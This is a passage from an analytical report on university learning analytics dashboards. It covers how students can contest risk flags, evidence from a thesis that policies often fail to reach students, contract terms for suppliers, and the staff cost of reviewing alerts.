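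Researchers sometimes face stricter rules on reuse. The University of Glasgow's *Guide to: Learning Analytics* says staff may not reuse non-anonymised data from human participants without the participants' permission. The university's ethics committee also advises against seeking permission or approval retrospectively. Researchers therefore have to think about later uses before collecting the data.

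Students also need a way to contest the new meaning given to their data. Clark recommends displaying the rule next to each flag (for example, amber means the bottom 25 percent for two weeks), with the reason for the rule, who set it and when they last reviewed it. Students and staff could add context to the flag, pause it or correct it, and the university would record the outcome.

Showing students the rule would also expose its weaknesses. Every week, some students will be in the bottom 25 percent, even if everyone works hard. A student who saw this could reasonably ask why the university treats her position as a sign of trouble.

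The commuter who studies offline could use such a procedure to explain that she is working even when she doesn't log in. One student in Clark's study wanted to report health problems, working hours, caring duties and the like so that the data would reflect real life. This would make some alerts more accurate, but it would also add sensitive facts to the record. A better procedure would let students mark a flag as misleading without giving a reason, and leave any further explanation to a private conversation.

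### Whether codes change practice

Clark's doctoral thesis (Lancaster University, 2026) compared 16 policy and sector documents with interviews with 19 students, academics, support staff and senior leaders at seven UK universities. The documents described learning analytics as a way to empower students and staff, but many interviewees were less certain that it did.

One student learned of the dashboard only because a lecturer mentioned it, and did not recall any policy or being told about it at induction. Another did not know who could see the data or what the university used them for. An academic who had to act on the system's flags had received no training and did not know how it defined engagement. Many of the universities had policies or principles, but these were not always visible or meaningful to the people using the system.

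The dashboards also changed how some students behaved. One logged in and opened documents they had already read just to look active. Another considered dropping a demanding module to avoid a second "red" rating. Such reactions harm learning and make the data worse, because the log then records students' attempts to look good on the dashboard.

Other students welcomed the attention. A foundation-year student whose engagement had fallen found it helpful to hear from the support team and felt noticed. As in Freccero and colleagues' London interviews, a student could both welcome the system and distrust it, depending on how the university used the data.

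Clark found that three features tended to distinguish supportive systems from surveillance. Staff could adjust and explain the alert thresholds, a person reviewed each alert before anyone contacted the student, and the message invited a conversation instead of implying that the student was at fault. At one university without these checks, a student who missed a few weeks after a bereavement received generic messages about disengagement, although the academic who described the case said she was not failing.

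Some support staff had changed the default settings themselves. They replaced daily counts with weekly averages, ignored clicks that only showed a login, and stopped alerts for students on approved leave or already in contact with support. They reported fewer false alerts and better responses from students. These are the staff's impressions, but the changes take little effort, and a university could easily test them by comparing alerts before and after.

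The study is good evidence of how a written policy can fail to reach students, but not of how often this happens. Nineteen people cannot represent a country's universities, and those with strong feelings may have been more willing to talk. The study also did not compare universities before and after they adopted a code, so it cannot show whether a code improved anything. Clark cites a 2024 survey in which 29 percent of UK universities used learning analytics in at least half of their courses, and that would be enough universities for a larger comparison.

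Research on AI policies found the same gap between rules and understanding. The Office for Students (England's higher education regulator) and the charity Advance HE spoke to more than 300 students and staff from over 120 institutions between June and September for the regulator's report *Making AI work for students* (2026). Many institutions had AI policies, but students were often unclear about whether and how they could use AI in assessed work. It was also usually impossible to establish whether a student had followed the policy.

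That research focused on teaching, assessment and AI skills, so it is only indirect evidence about risk scores. Still, students have a strong reason to learn the rules on assessed work, because a mistake could lead to a misconduct case. They have much less reason to read a learning analytics policy, so they are probably even less likely to know what it contains. A short explanation beside the score would reach more of them than a document on the university's website.

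### Supplier contracts

Outside companies often run the systems that a university's code is supposed to govern. Sheffield Hallam University, for example, uses Jisc's learning analytics services, and the university's *Data Usage* explains that Jisc holds the data with Amazon. The university can let its own staff see data only on students they support professionally, but it needs contracts to control what other organisations do.

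Jisc is unusual in both writing the sector's code and selling the software, as its *Learning analytics* product page shows. Its experience with universities may make the code more practical. But Jisc also has a commercial reason to favour rules that its product can meet, so a university should not treat the code as an independent assessment of that product.

Surrey requires contracts and data-sharing agreements before it gives outside organisations access to learning analytics data, and Varadaraju and Vijayakumar ask universities to confirm what a supplier may do with the data. A useful contract would forbid the supplier from training other products on student records without the university's permission. It would also require the supplier to delete all copies by a set date and provide enough information to test the model and explain individual scores. The supplier would also have to give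 notice before changing how it calculates scores, because a routine software update could otherwise change which students the university flags without review by the committee that approved the system.

After the Canvas breach, the University of Melbourne waited until September for data on messages stolen in the spring. A contract could also require the supplier to identify the types of data involved in a breach within days and deliver copies of affected messages by a fixed deadline. A single university may struggle to get such terms from a large company, but several universities buying together would have a better chance.

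### The cost of oversight

Reviewing alerts takes time that a university could otherwise spend on students. Jisc's *The future of learning analytics* acknowledges that interventions can create a substantial workload for staff. In Clark's study, staff in some departments had to contact every student on a weekly list, even when they thought a flag was wrong, and contacting students became a task to complete rather than a conversation.

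Suppose a university with 20,000 students flags 5 percent of them each week. If someone spends five minutes checking each of the 1,000 alerts, the checks take about 83 hours, more than two full-time staff work in a week. Half-hour meetings with 300 of the students would take another 150 hours. If better settings removed a quarter of the alerts, the university would save about 21 hours of checking a week, more than half of one full-time person's week.

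Training, audits and appeals add to the cost. Sheffield Hallam University requires staff to complete training in unconscious bias and data protection before they use learning analytics. Advisers can learn from such training why a score may be wrong, but they still need time to check individual scores.

Fees from retained students can pay for some of this work. One of the documents Clark analysed reports that learning analytics helped an institution protect more than £100,000 in fee income. That might pay for two or three support staff, but the checks and meetings in the example need about six. The figure also covers only income, some of which might have come from students who would have stayed anyway.

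A university that cannot afford to check its alerts can reduce their number or use simpler ones. It could start by flagging missing assignments in first-year courses, which lecturers already know about and students can easily dispute. Adding Wi-Fi records, library visits and late-night logins would create more data to secure, more errors to investigate and more inferences to explain, so the budget for a new data source should cover the staff who will do that work.
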